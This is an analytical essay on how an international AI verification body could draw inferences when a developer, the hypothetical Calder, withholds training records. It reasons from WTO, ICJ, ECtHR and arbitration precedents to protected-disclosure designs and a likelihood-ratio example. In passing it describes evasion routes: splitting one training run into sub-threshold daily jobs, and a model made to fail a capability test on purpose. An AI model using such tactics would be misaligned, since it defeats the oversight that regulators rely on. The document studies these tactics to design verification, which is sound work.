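Canada's refusals did not protect it on every claim. Brazil won its claim against a programme called Technology Partnerships Canada, even though Canada had withheld other information too, some of it under ministerial privilege. The panel had sixteen separate pieces of factual evidence to weigh on that claim. The Appellate Body noted that Brazil could start a new case over the EDC and use a provision of the subsidies agreement to request the information again.

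The evidence against Calder is incomplete in much the same way as Brazil's evidence about the loan. Brazil knew that the financing existed and how long it ran, but not whether the terms were generous. The body knows that the chips ran and for how long, but not whether they worked on a single job. Two careful panels could read the same file and disagree about whether a refusal to provide the missing information justifies an adverse inference, and under the standard in *Canada – Aircraft* an appeal court would have to uphold both decisions. That much discretion is tolerable when the question is whether an airline got a cheap loan, but governments deciding whether to join an agreement that could shut down their AI companies would probably want to know in advance how the body would use it.

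### Turkey's rice certificates

When the United States challenged Turkey's restrictions on rice imports, it had far more evidence than Brazil had. Importers needed a Certificate of Control from Turkey's agriculture ministry. They could bring in a limited quota at a reduced tariff if they also bought Turkish rice, or pay the full tariff of 34 to 45 per cent without buying Turkish rice. The United States alleged that for long periods the ministry had refused certificates for rice outside the quota to help Turkish farmers sell their crop.

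Turkey insisted that it had routinely approved certificates. Its initial count was 2,223 certificates since 2003, according to a panel question reproduced in *U.S. Answers to the Panel's First Set of Questions* (2006), a filing by the Office of the United States Trade Representative. Turkey later put the number at 2,242. It said that it had approved 95 per cent of applications and that well over half of the certificates were for rice outside the quota.

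If this was true, the certificates were an excellent defence, and the panel repeatedly asked for copies, which it was willing to accept with the confidential parts blacked out. It also asked for 56 applications that the ministry had rejected and then approved after the importers resubmitted them, which the United States considered the most important evidence. Turkey produced summaries of the certificates and a list of the rejections with reasons, but no copies, even redacted ones. It said a domestic criminal law on confidential information prevented disclosure. The panel did not find the risk of leaks and prosecutions entirely credible. Whether a state may rely on its own law in this way is a separate question.

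Turkey eventually offered to show the 56 applications to the panel and the WTO's staff, provided that the United States did not see them. The panel declined, because WTO rules forbid it to communicate privately with one side. It also noted that Turkey had never asked for special procedures to protect confidential information. Canada had asked for such procedures, though it then rejected them.

Meanwhile, the United States had several kinds of evidence that did not depend on Turkey's cooperation:

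- A handful of letters rejecting importers' applications.
- Internal "Letters of Acceptance" recommending that the minister suspend certificates for a time. Turkey said they had no legal force, but according to a USTR submission at least two Turkish courts had treated them as binding when importers sued.
- A letter in which a Turkish minister promised the US Trade Representative that certificates would be available from 1 April 2006. The panel took this to mean that they had not been available before.
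- Turkey's own import figures. These appear in the panel's report, the WTO's *Turquía – Medidas que afectan a la importación de arroz* (2007), and show only one shipment of American rice outside the quota between September 2003 and April 2005.

That shipment was 611 tonnes. American exporters usually send 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes at a time and ship less often than Turkey's nearer suppliers, so a few months without a shipment would have meant little, but almost none for about a year and a half is much harder to explain. Turkey did not appear to dispute the figures, but replied that rice had arrived from other countries in the same period.

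The panel decided that the United States had made a prima facie case, and then looked to Turkey for a rebuttal. Because Turkey had not supported its claim of routine approvals, the panel drew "appropriate inferences" and found that Turkey had denied or failed to grant certificates at various times from September 2003. The USTR's *Measures Affecting the Importation of Rice* records that WTO members adopted the report on 22 October 2007, and that Turkey later agreed to comply by 22 April 2008.

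The panel's draft used the phrase "adverse inferences". The United States, which was winning, asked the panel to change it because the phrase appeared only in an annex to the subsidies agreement. It may also have been thinking of cases in which it would be the one withholding documents. The new wording did not affect the panel's reasoning.

The inference in *Turkey – Rice* had a fairly modest effect, so the case is a weaker precedent for a tough line on secrecy than it sometimes seems. It stopped Turkey from escaping a case that the United States had already made. Greenberg and Lautenschlager would call this an "improper" inference. To be in the same position against Calder, the body would need something like the minister's letter, perhaps a message from a Calder manager telling customers that the whole cluster would be unavailable for three weeks. It could then treat Calder's unsupported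 claim to have been serving customers as the panel treated Turkey's claim about the certificates.

### When a refusal costs nothing

A few years earlier, the United States had withheld documents in a dispute with the European Communities over its restriction on imports of wheat gluten, a protein used in baking. It had imposed the restriction after an investigation by its trade commission, whose published report left out figures that the United States considered confidential. The panel asked for the figures and offered a choice of two procedures for protecting them. The United States rejected both and, like Turkey later, offered to show the figures to the panel alone. The panel refused the offer and decided the case on the evidence it had, without drawing the adverse inferences that the Europeans wanted.

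On appeal in 2000, the WTO's Appellate Body wrote that it "deplore[d]" the American conduct. It still rejected the European complaint that the panel should have drawn inferences from the refusal, because the refusal was an important fact but one the panel had to weigh with the others. The Europeans had also failed to specify which facts supported which inference, saying only that the inferences should have favoured them. The United States lost the case on other grounds, so withholding the disputed figures did not save the restriction, but the only penalty for withholding them was a rebuke.

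Annex V of the WTO's subsidies agreement, the annex the United States mentioned in *Turkey – Rice*, is stricter. It covers evidence about subsidies that are lawful unless they cause certain kinds of harm to another member's trade. Every member "shall cooperate" in gathering this evidence. If the subsidising government does not, the complainant may present its case using the evidence it can get and describe the failure to cooperate. The panel may complete the record with the best information otherwise available and "should draw adverse inferences" from any party's failure to cooperate.

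Annex V says that a panel "should" draw an adverse inference, and how strict the annex is depends on what "should" means. In *Canada – Aircraft*, the Appellate Body read "should" as imposing a duty on governments to answer. If the word has the same force in Annex V, a panel must draw the inference, and the European appeal over wheat gluten would have been much stronger under such a rule. The Appellate Body admired the annex's "impressive detail" but used it only to show that panels in other subsidy cases must have the *power* to draw an inference. It did not decide whether panels under the annex must draw one.

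Annex V also guards against unreasonable requests. Before drawing an inference, the panel must consider advice from a representative who oversees the gathering of information on whether the requests were reasonable and whether the parties made a timely effort to comply. This would suit an AI agreement, since Calder's host state might suspect a rival government of using the body to obtain engineering secrets. An official who had followed the exchange from the start could tell the body whether twenty days of job records was a reasonable request.

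Another provision deals with tactical delay. If a party unreasonably withholds information that would support its own position, the panel should ordinarily not ask for it later. Otherwise a government could wait to see how the case was going and then release only the helpful parts. But applying this rule strictly to a trigger finding could be dangerous. If Calder finally offered records showing no long run, it would be perverse to ignore them and declare that a forbidden model existed. An AI agreement could penalise the delay but still admit the records as evidence.

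Annex V also does not specify which inference to draw, so a body following the same instruction would still have to decide what to infer from Calder's refusal.

### Facts available

Trade law deals with withheld evidence differently, starting before any dispute reaches the WTO. National authorities such as the US Department of Commerce investigate whether foreign companies are benefiting from subsidies or dumping goods, which usually means selling them abroad for less than at home. If they are, and the imports are harming domestic producers, the government can impose an extra duty. Investigators send the companies questionnaires but cannot compel them to answer.

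Article 6.8 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement lets an investigating authority decide using the "facts available" when a company refuses access to necessary information, does not provide it within a reasonable time or significantly impedes the investigation. The facts available are whatever other information the authority has, including the allegations in the domestic industry's original complaint. Article 12.7 of the subsidies agreement is nearly identical and also covers governments that do not answer.

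This is closer to Calder's situation than *Canada – Aircraft* or *Turkey – Rice*. The party withholding the evidence is often a company, and the investigator needs a number to set a rate of duty. Adverse inferences are poorly suited to producing numbers, as arbitrators have found when asked to infer an amount of damages. Under the facts-available rule, the investigator takes the number from another source.

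Annex II of the Anti-Dumping Agreement sets out how investigators should use the rule. They must specify the information they want and warn the company that they may otherwise rely on the facts available. They should not reject imperfect answers from a company that did its best. If they use secondary sources, such as the domestic industry's complaint, they should use them with "special circumspection" and check them against independent sources where practicable. Under the annex, a company that withholds information may end up worse off than if it had cooperated.

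The subsidies agreement has no such annex, so the Appellate Body had to supply a limit. In a dispute over Mexican duties on American rice, it held that the facts an authority uses should reasonably replace the missing information. A *Guest Post* (2015) on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog discusses how this phrase was interpreted in *US – Carbon Steel (India)*, a 2014 case about American duties on Indian steel. There the Appellate Body explained that an authority may use the rule only to replace "necessary information" missing from the record, not any information it would have liked to have.

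Calder's case shows why the limit matters. Calder refused to disclose the number of operations in its longest run, and the body knows only that the number cannot exceed 3.5 × 10²⁴. Treating that ceiling as the actual figure could be a mistake, because other evidence may lower it. Suppose invoices from Calder's customers show that they paid for 80 per cent of the available computing. The remaining fifth is about 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so even if Calder used all of it for one training run, the run was legal. If customers paid for only half, about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations remain. That is enough for a violation, but the body would still need some reason to think that the remainder went into a single run.

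In this example, the replacement facts can clear Calder despite its refusal. The trade rules allow this, since a decision on the facts available can go either way. An investigator who ignored the invoices and used the ceiling would be choosing a fact because it was bad for Calder, rather than replacing the missing records.

The US Department of Commerce has a practice called "adverse facts available", in which it selects facts that count against a company it considers uncooperative. Canada challenged one version of the practice after the United States imposed duties in December 2015 on Canadian supercalendered paper, a glossy paper used in magazines. Commerce had been asking companies about any other government assistance they received. When it later discovered assistance that a company had not mentioned, it treated the omission as a failure to cooperate and applied adverse facts.

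A panel broadly found that this practice had improperly driven up duties, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO finds U.S. wrongly applies adverse facts available in win for Canada*. The Appellate Body upheld the finding under Article 12.7 in February 2020. In the WTO report, one judge wrote a separate opinion on whether the practice counted as "ongoing conduct", the label under which Canada had challenged it. The main finding seems right, because an undisclosed payment shows that the company's answers were incomplete but does not show, without further facts, that the payment was a subsidy for the paper under investigation. Likewise, if an inspector found a job that Calder had left off its declaration, the body would still have to find out whether the job was training and how large it was.

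It remains unclear how far investigators may go in making the use of adverse facts a general policy. China challenged a broader American policy, and in 2017 the Appellate Body agreed that it existed as a general rule that would apply to future cases, according to the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group. But the Appellate Body declined to decide whether the rule was compatible with Article 6.8 and Annex II.

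### The case law without an Appellate Body

The Appellate Body can no longer answer that question. The United States accused it of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments, so since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new appeals. It could issue the paper ruling in February 2020 only because it had already held the hearing. The last member's term ended in November 2020.

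Panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can block adoption of the panel's report by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. This makes an adverse inference less of a threat. When Turkey withheld the certificates, it risked losing the case and having to change its import rules. A government that withheld them today could lose and then avoid having to change its rules by appealing.

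The old rulings still have much of their influence. They never formally bound panels in later disputes, but panels usually followed them. Some governments have agreed to replace appeals with arbitration, and the arbitrators still rely on Appellate Body reports. For example, the WTO award in a 2022 case about Turkish rules on medicines cites several of them. The European Union, China, Canada and Brazil belong to a standing arrangement for such arbitrations, but the United States does not.

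*Canada – Aircraft* is therefore still the best guide to how a WTO panel would treat a refusal, but no appeal court can correct a panel that applies it badly or settle the questions it left open. It is also the sort of ruling that made American officials distrust the Appellate Body, since the judges read "should" as imposing a duty and found that panels could draw inferences from a refusal, a power the treaty does not mention. The United States would be unlikely to let a new AI body develop its powers in the same way. If the parties want the body to draw such inferences, they will have to write that power into the agreement.

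## When secrecy excuses a refusal

Canada and Turkey both told WTO panels that their documents were too confidential to hand over. Canada undermined its claim by rejecting protective procedures it had proposed, and Turkey by never asking for any. Calder could make a stronger claim, because its records probably contain information its rivals would want. Treating every claim of secrecy as an admission would sometimes condemn a company that was only protecting its business. But the body would never see a job record if it accepted every claim, since any developer can say its records are confidential.

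### When a tribunal finds secrecy "compelling"

Article 9(2) of the International Bar Association's rules of evidence lists the grounds on which an arbitral tribunal must exclude a document or refuse to order its production. Point (e) covers commercial or technical confidentiality. Point (f) covers "special political or institutional sensitivity", which includes evidence that a government has classified as secret. Both points apply only if the tribunal finds the reason compelling, so a company or government cannot withhold a document merely by marking it confidential.

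In its commentary on the rules, the International Bar Association (2021) says, for example, that a party might reasonably object to showing a competitor its product formulae, its business plans or the terms it offers customers, or to producing documents if the other side's past behaviour suggests they would leak. In both examples, the strength of the objection depends on who would receive the document. Calder's worry about rivals is serious if the body would pass the job records to a government with its own AI companies, but much less so if one engineer with no ties to the industry would read them in a locked room.

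The objection may also cover only part of a document. Since 2020, Article 9(2) has expressly let a tribunal exclude evidence "in whole or in part". Calder's job records would show when each job started and stopped, how many chips it used and whether it trained a model or ran an existing one. They might also include code and settings that reveal Calder's engineering methods. A tribunal could let Calder withhold the code and settings and order it to produce the rest.

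Article 9(5) lets the tribunal make "suitable" arrangements for confidential evidence. It can order redacted copies, forbid the recipients to pass them on, or let lawyers see documents that their clients may not. The commentary suggests that a party could list the documents it is withholding and give its reasons. Even that list might be awkward for Calder, because the body could learn most of what it wanted to know from an entry for a single training job lasting nineteen days.

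Sometimes a tribunal can judge an objection only by reading the document, but reading it would do the harm the objecting party fears. In these "exceptional circumstances", Article 3(8) lets the tribunal appoint an independent expert to read the document in confidence and report on the objection. If the tribunal upholds the objection, the expert may not reveal the protected contents to the tribunal or the other side.

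An Article 3(8) expert would tell the body only whether Calder's records contained trade secrets, not whether Calder had crossed the threshold. The commentary describes a broader use, in which the expert also reports the document's non-confidential content, and this could include the size of Calder's longest training run. An ordinary tribunal-appointed expert under Article 6 would be a poor choice, because Article 6(5) lets the parties examine whatever the expert examined. That rule sensibly protects against secret evidence, but here it could expose Calder's records to the state that accused it.

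Under these rules, the body could draw an inference from Calder's continued refusal only after rejecting Calder's objection and ordering production. Article 3(7) rules out an order if any of the grounds for exclusion applies. So if the body upheld the objection, it could not draw an inference and would have to prove its case without the records. If it upheld the objection only for the code, Calder could withhold the code without risking an inference, but would still have to produce its start and stop times to avoid one.

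A successful objection can therefore greatly benefit a party with something to hide, so there is good reason to have someone check it. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, once accepted a claim of secrecy without checking it, and historians have since read the withheld file.

### Naval secrecy in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain sued Albania for the damage, and Albania complained that the British squadron had violated its sovereignty. Each government knew facts that the other could not easily prove.

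In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain could not prove directly what Albania had known about the mines in its waters. The International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of those waters did not shift the burden of proof. But because that control kept evidence out of Britain's reach, the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

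The Court had plenty of evidence from which to draw inferences. Albania had watched the channel closely enough to fire on passing ships. When it learned of the minefield, it protested about the British navy's movements but not about the mines. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and naval experts calculated that laying the field would have taken at least two hours. The experts went to an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night and could see and hear a blacked-out motor vessel in the channel. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

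Albania wanted to know the British squadron's orders. Warships may pass through such a strait in peacetime if their passage is "innocent", and orders to spy or provoke a fight might have shown that it was not. The Court asked Britain for the orders, known as XCU. Article 49 of the Court's Statute lets it call for documents and requires it to take formal note of a refusal. Britain's representative pleaded naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders.

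The Court said it could not draw any conclusions from this refusal that differed from those it drew from the events themselves. The events favoured Britain, because the ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position and had not fired even after two of them hit mines. The judges found the passage lawful, though they condemned a minesweeping operation that Britain carried out in the same waters three weeks later.

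Britain eventually released XCU and the correspondence about it. Carty's *The Corfu Channel Case* (2004) uses these files to show that security was not the real reason for the refusal. Officials had discussed handing over the orders without the sensitive passages, but they feared losing the case. The Attorney General, Hartley Shawcross, at first favoured disclosure because a refusal might look more sinister than the orders did. He later decided that disclosure would probably cost Britain its damages, while a refusal would only cause suspicion, and wrote of "the disagreeable necessity of suppressing evidence". The Admiralty advised letting the Court judge the squadron by its actions on the day, and the Court did so.

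Britain's own lawyers would have agreed with an inference that the orders would hurt its case. The Foreign Office's legal adviser thought the orders gave the impression that the main purpose of the voyage was to see whether the Albanians would fire and to hit back hard if they did, and he added that this impression was true. But Britain might still have won. The Court accepted that a state could lawfully send ships to test Albania's attitude, and Carty thinks the deception was probably unnecessary. So even a correct inference about a document may not decide the case, as Van Houtte warns.

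The Court's real mistake was not testing Britain's excuse. It had already sent naval officers to inspect the Albanian coast, and it could have asked one of them to read XCU and report whether it contained naval secrets and, if so, whether Britain could black them out. The body would make the same mistake if it accepted Calder's word that the job records could not be separated from the engineering methods.

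### The blacked-out minutes in Bosnia v. Serbia

Nearly sixty years later, the Court had to decide whether Serbia was responsible for genocide in Bosnia in the 1990s. Some of the most promising evidence was in the records of the Supreme Defence Council, which directed the Yugoslav army. Serbia had produced copies with passages blacked out. It said the Council had classified the records as a military secret and that a later government had classified them for national security reasons.

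Bosnia asked twice for unedited copies of the documents Serbia had redacted. It also argued that Serbia's refusal should reverse the burden of proof, especially on whether the killers' acts were legally attributable to Serbia. The International Court of Justice (2007) turned down both requests for the documents, noting that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, particularly from the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The court said it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions, but it drew none from the redactions. It required "fully conclusive" evidence for a charge this grave. It held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica and to punish those responsible, but did not find that Serbia had committed it.

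Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softic, says in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* that the Court told his team it had enough evidence to reach a decision. That was true, but it does not rule out that the missing passages could have helped Bosnia, because a court can always rule against a claimant who has not proved the case.

The Court's vice-president, Al-Khasawneh (2007), made this complaint more forcefully in *Application of Genocide Convention*. He thought it reasonable to expect that the documents would have clarified both Serbia's intent and its responsibility for the killings. He called the Court's explanation worse than its failure to act, because Article 49 required it to note Serbia's refusal and it had noted Bosnia's suggestion instead. In his view, the refusal should either have shifted the burden of proof or allowed the Court to draw inferences more freely. In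 a dissent published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 2007), Ahmed Mahiou also criticised the Court for not using its powers, although Bosnia had chosen him as its judge for the case.

The dissenters were right that the Court should have asked for the documents. If it had, Serbia would have had to produce them, propose some protection or openly refuse. Al-Khasawneh is less convincing on the burden of proof. He relied on the *Corfu Channel* judgment, which allows freer inferences when one state controls the evidence but does not shift the burden because of control alone. Refusing to disclose evidence goes further than controlling it, but making a state disprove genocide because it had blacked out some meeting minutes would be a large step.

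### Russia's classified decision and Poland's secret prison

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints by individuals against governments, has clearer rules. Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges governments to give the court the facilities it needs to investigate. Rule 44C of the court's rules lets it draw whatever inferences it considers appropriate when a party fails to provide evidence the court has requested or to volunteer relevant information. Because the two provisions are separate, the judges can hold that a government has broken its duty to cooperate without inferring anything about the facts.

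That is roughly what happened in *Janowiec v. Russia* (2013). Relatives of Polish prisoners whom the Soviet secret police had murdered in 1940, at Katyn and elsewhere, complained about Russia's investigation. Russian prosecutors had closed it in 2004 and classified their decision. When the European Court of Human Rights asked for a copy of the decision, Russia replied that its law on state secrets did not allow it to provide one.

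The judges held unanimously that Russia had broken Article 38. The Russian courts had never seriously examined why the decision needed to be secret, and Russia could have removed sensitive passages, supplied a summary or asked the Strasbourg court to restrict access. But the relatives gained little, because the court also held that it had no power to judge the investigation itself. The main reason was that the killings took place a decade before the Convention existed, which no inference about the contents of the decision could have changed.

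In *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014), a Saudi prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, said that the CIA had held and tortured him at a secret site in Poland in 2002 and 2003. Poland would neither confirm nor deny this, and it refused to hand over documents from its own criminal investigation, arguing that the court's rules on confidential evidence were not detailed enough. The judges answered that they could restrict access to the documents, and that Poland had to set up whatever domestic procedures it needed. They found that Poland had broken Article 38 and that they could draw inferences from its conduct.

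The judges also had flight records, declassified CIA documents, a Red Cross report on the treatment of detainees, the findings of European inquiries and expert testimony heard in private. From this evidence they found beyond reasonable doubt that the CIA had held al-Nashiri in Poland and that Poland had known what the CIA was doing there. Later that year a former Polish president, Aleksander Kwaśniewski, admitted that Poland had given the CIA a site, though he denied knowing about torture.

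The judges could be firm about Poland's refusal partly because they did not need the refusal to prove much. Calder has left no equivalent of the flight records in that case. The body could treat the secrecy excuse as the Strasbourg court did, but *Al Nashiri* does not justify substituting a refusal for other evidence.

Arbitral tribunals in investment cases also check whether the excuse fits the facts. In *Metal-Tech v. Uzbekistan* (2013), according to *The institute for making an adverse inference*, a company said its witnesses would be in danger if they testified against Uzbekistan. The tribunal drew an adverse inference because none of them lived there. In a 2023 case against Tanzania, another tribunal declined to draw one, saying that criminal investigations were confidential and the other evidence was sufficient. Poland had given a similar reason at the European Court of Human Rights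 and failed, so the kind of secrecy claimed doesn't reliably predict the result.

### Managed access at chemical plants

Courts usually deal with secrecy after a party has refused to hand over evidence, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with it during the inspection. Like the draft AI agreement, the convention provides for challenge inspections, and the suspected site may be a commercial factory with trade secrets. Under its rules on "managed access", the inspected state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to test samples only for the presence or absence of banned chemicals and related substances, so they do not learn the recipe for a legal product. It may also have them pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering every one.

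In return, a state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the concern by other means. For instance, a state that has covered a machine might lift part of the cover, and one that has closed a room might let the inspectors look in from the doorway. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received.

Managed access is a better model for an AI agreement than the arbitration rules in one respect. When an arbitral tribunal upholds an objection, the objecting party doesn't have to provide anything else. Under managed access, Calder's host state could protect the job records, but it would have to offer other evidence of what the chips had done. The state also knows better than the body which alternatives would be harmless to disclose.

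The convention does not specify what to conclude if the alternatives fail, and a state could make every reasonable effort and still leave the inspectors unsure. There is also little practice to learn from, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

### Showing AI records without giving them away

Protected disclosure means showing evidence under limits on who sees it, what they see and what they keep. Several kinds would suit Calder's records, and some need no new technology.

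A reading room is the simplest option. In American patent cases, software companies often show their source code on a computer with no internet connection, in a room where the other side's experts can take notes and print a limited number of pages. Calder could do the same with twenty days of job records, which should be much easier to read than source code. The weakness is that an engineer who learns how Calder arranges its training jobs will remember it, and may work for a rival next year.

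It is also possible now for a single neutral expert to read the records and report only a conclusion. The expert still learns the secrets, and everyone else has to trust the expert's reading without being able to check it. That would be hard to arrange between Washington and Beijing, which might each insist on appointing an expert. Calder's secrets would then go to two experts, one of whom might report to a government that wanted its methods.

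The expert could also answer a single yes-or-no question, as the chemical inspectors do when they test a sample only for banned substances. The body should ask whether any *model* received more than 10²⁴ FLOP of training on those chips during the twenty days. If it asked whether any *job* had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, Calder could truthfully say no after splitting one long run into twenty daily jobs of about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, each continuing from the model that the last one had saved.

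One answer reveals little else, but a series can reveal a lot. The body knows that Calder's total is between zero and 3.5 × 10²⁴. If it could keep asking with new thresholds, halving the range each time, ten questions would fix the total to within about 3 × 10²¹. An agreement should therefore settle the question in advance and limit follow-ups. It should also require the expert to check the answer against the records, because otherwise the body has only Calder's word.

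Hardware attestation would reduce the need for a human reader. A chip can sign a statement about itself with a built-in secret key, and outsiders can check it. Chips like Calder's can already sign statements about their identity and the low-level software they are running, but not about how many operations went into training a particular model. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it, could in principle show that a run stayed under the limit. Neither method is ready to settle a case like Calder's, and neither could do much about a run that finished before anyone had set up the system to record it.

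Calder could already use a more modest cryptographic tool. At the end of each day, it could send the body a digital fingerprint of its job records, a short code that changes if anyone alters the records and reveals practically nothing about their contents. In a dispute, an expert could confirm that the records Calder showed were the ones it had fingerprinted. This would expose later tampering but not a log that was false from the start, so the expert would still have to compare the log with the power records.

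*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets a demanding standard for all such methods, which it calls filterability. The answer about compliance must be separable from everything else a monitor might learn, and the inspected party must be able to verify what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they happen to see is not enough. An ordinary reading room does badly by this standard because Calder cannot audit what a visitor remembers. A fixed question does better, particularly if the expert works on Calder's premises and takes nothing away.

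Even attestations can leak sensitive information. A long series of them may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may reveal how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. A rival government could combine this information with satellite images and job advertisements, or store it until it has better tools for analysing it. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that their methods would work against a hostile state.

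If some leakage is unavoidable, a developer cannot be entitled to refuse every request that leaks something, because it could then refuse them all. The body would have to decide how much leakage is acceptable, which is partly a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. Governments would be wiser to agree on a limit for AI leakage before a dispute, when nobody knows whose data centre will be the first under suspicion.

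### How an offer weakens the excuse

Secrecy explains a refusal only if disclosure would cause the harm the developer says it fears. Suppose the body first offers to accept the records without the code and settings. Calder replies that an expert could still work out its methods from the pattern of jobs, and it may be right. The body then offers to send one expert, whom Calder can reject for a conflict of interest. Calder says that any good engineer might later join a competitor. The body then offers to bar the expert from working for a rival for several years, and to have the expert work on Calder's premises and answer only the question about 10²⁴ operations.

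Calder can refuse that too, but its original explanation is now very weak, because rivals would learn only whether it had kept to a limit it says it kept to. If it has a different reason, such as a contract with a military customer, it should say so, and the body can look for an expert with the right security clearance. How much an unexplained refusal should raise the probability of a violation is a separate calculation.

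The same reasoning protects Calder when the offer does not answer its objection. An expert employed by a competitor would not answer it, and neither would a promise of confidentiality from a body that, like the one in Article X, had to pass everything to the United States and China. If the body wants its inferences to withstand challenge, it has to set up the reading room before it faults developers for refusing to use it.

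The body also shouldn't have to guess what Calder would accept. A fairer procedure would combine the arbitral tribunal's power to set terms with the duty under managed access to suggest alternatives. Calder would identify the sensitive parts of the records and propose a way to answer the question without them. If it rejected every offer and proposed nothing, the body could overrule its objection and order a protected answer. Disobeying that order would be much better grounds for an adverse inference than Calder's refusal to hand over its complete records.

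### Information that is dangerous to share

Some information is dangerous to disclose even if the developer has no commercial reason to hide it, such as a way to make a pathogen more infectious or a flaw in software that hospitals use. Confidentiality agreements are a weak protection for this information. A company can sue for its losses if a trade secret leaks, but a court cannot retract instructions for an attack once they are public.

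Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) relied on this kind of reason on 5 December. They announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and that both companies were moving sooner than planned to newer cryptographic standards that do not share the flaws.

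No international body had asked the companies for anything, so this was not a refusal like Calder's. It is still a useful example of how to handle a hazard, because the companies promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it about what to publish and when. The danger was a reason to choose the audience carefully, and a developer that told nobody would find it harder to rely on the same excuse.

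A company's record can also help show whether it applies the excuse consistently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) publicly described two other findings, an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and an attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. A company that publishes harmless findings and withholds dangerous ones is more believable than one that cites a hazard whenever a regulator asks a question.

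For a compute threshold, the excuse should rarely succeed, because nobody can learn how to attack a bank from the number of operations in a training run. The excuse is a little stronger for dates. Anthropic and OpenAI do not explain why they withheld their timelines, but exact dates might help others estimate how much work such a discovery takes. Job records contain many dates, so the body could avoid the problem by asking only for the total number of operations.

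A capability threshold is a harder case, because proof that a model has crossed it may itself be the dangerous information. Suppose an agreement required developers to stop training any model that could break widely used cryptography. The most direct evidence would be a working attack, which no sensible developer would give to a committee of governments. An expert could instead create a new key, challenge the model to forge a signature for it, and report only whether the model succeeded, without seeing the method. But if the model succeeded, every government on the committee would learn that the signature scheme had a weakness worth looking for. A failure would prove little if the developer could make the model fail on purpose.

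Deciding whom to tell would also be much more contentious than it was in December. American companies could report to their own government, but an international body would probably include China, and the American government might forbid the companies to tell that body anything. The developer's concern about a hazard would then become a state secret, as in *Corfu Channel*, and the body would need someone both governments trusted to check that the danger was real.

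## How much a refusal proves

Suppose Calder has refused both the original request and the protected offer, which would have let one independent expert, working on Calder's premises, report whether any model had received more than 10²⁴ operations of training. The refusal looks suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how often a developer that had stayed within the limit would also refuse. The *likelihood ratio* of a refusal is how many times more probable the refusal is if the developer exceeded the limit than if it did not.

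### A worked example

Suppose that of 100 developers in Calder's position, 20 crossed the threshold (the guilty) and 80 did not (the innocent). Every figure in this example is invented, because nobody knows how often AI developers would refuse an international body.

The body first asks all 100 developers for their complete job records. Of the 20 guilty developers, 18 (90 per cent) refuse. The records also contain engineering methods, so 48 of the 80 innocent developers (60 per cent) refuse too. Only 18 of the 66 refusals come from guilty developers, so a refusal raises the chance that a developer crossed the threshold from 20 per cent to 27 per cent.

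Now suppose the body makes the protected offer instead. Some guilty developers accept it and hope to fool the expert, but 80 per cent, or 16, refuse. Innocent developers have much less to fear than before, so only 10 per cent, or eight, refuse. Sixteen of the 24 refusals come from guilty developers, so the chance that a developer who refuses is guilty is 67 per cent.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5 for refusing the full records and 80 ÷ 10 = 8 for refusing the protected offer. Multiplying 0.25 by the ratio gives new odds of 0.375 in the first case and 2 in the second, or 27 and 67 per cent as before.

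The body can add other evidence by multiplying again. Suppose it learns that Calder's customers paid for only a small part of the available computing, which is six times more likely if Calder crossed the threshold than if it did not.

| What the body knows | Combined ratio | Chance that the developer crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting estimate | 1 | 20% |
| It refused to hand over full records | 1.5 | 27% |
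| It refused a protected offer | 8 | 67% |
| Other evidence only | 6 | 60% |
| Other evidence, and it refused full records | 9 | 69% |
| Other evidence, and it refused a protected offer | 48 | 92% |

In the fifth row, the refusal adds only nine points to what the other evidence would have shown alone, because many innocent developers also refuse. When 60 per cent of them do, the ratio cannot rise above 1.67, and a refusal would raise the chance of guilt only to 29 per cent even if every guilty developer refused. Pressing harder for the full records would do little to change this, but the body can make a refusal much stronger evidence by making an offer that innocent developers have no good reason to reject.

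### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the developer crossed the threshold. For instance, innocent developers with few paying customers must be no more likely to refuse than other innocent developers.

Few invoices and a refusal could easily have the same innocent cause. An innocent developer that reserves most of its chips for a secret military project would have few invoices and be reluctant to admit an expert. Suppose that innocent developers with few invoices refuse the protected offer 40 per cent of the time, although only 10 per cent of all innocent developers do. For a company like Calder, the refusal has a ratio of 80 ÷ 40 = 2, and the final figure falls from 92 per cent to 75 per cent. The body should therefore ask whether one innocent explanation could account for everything it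 has seen.

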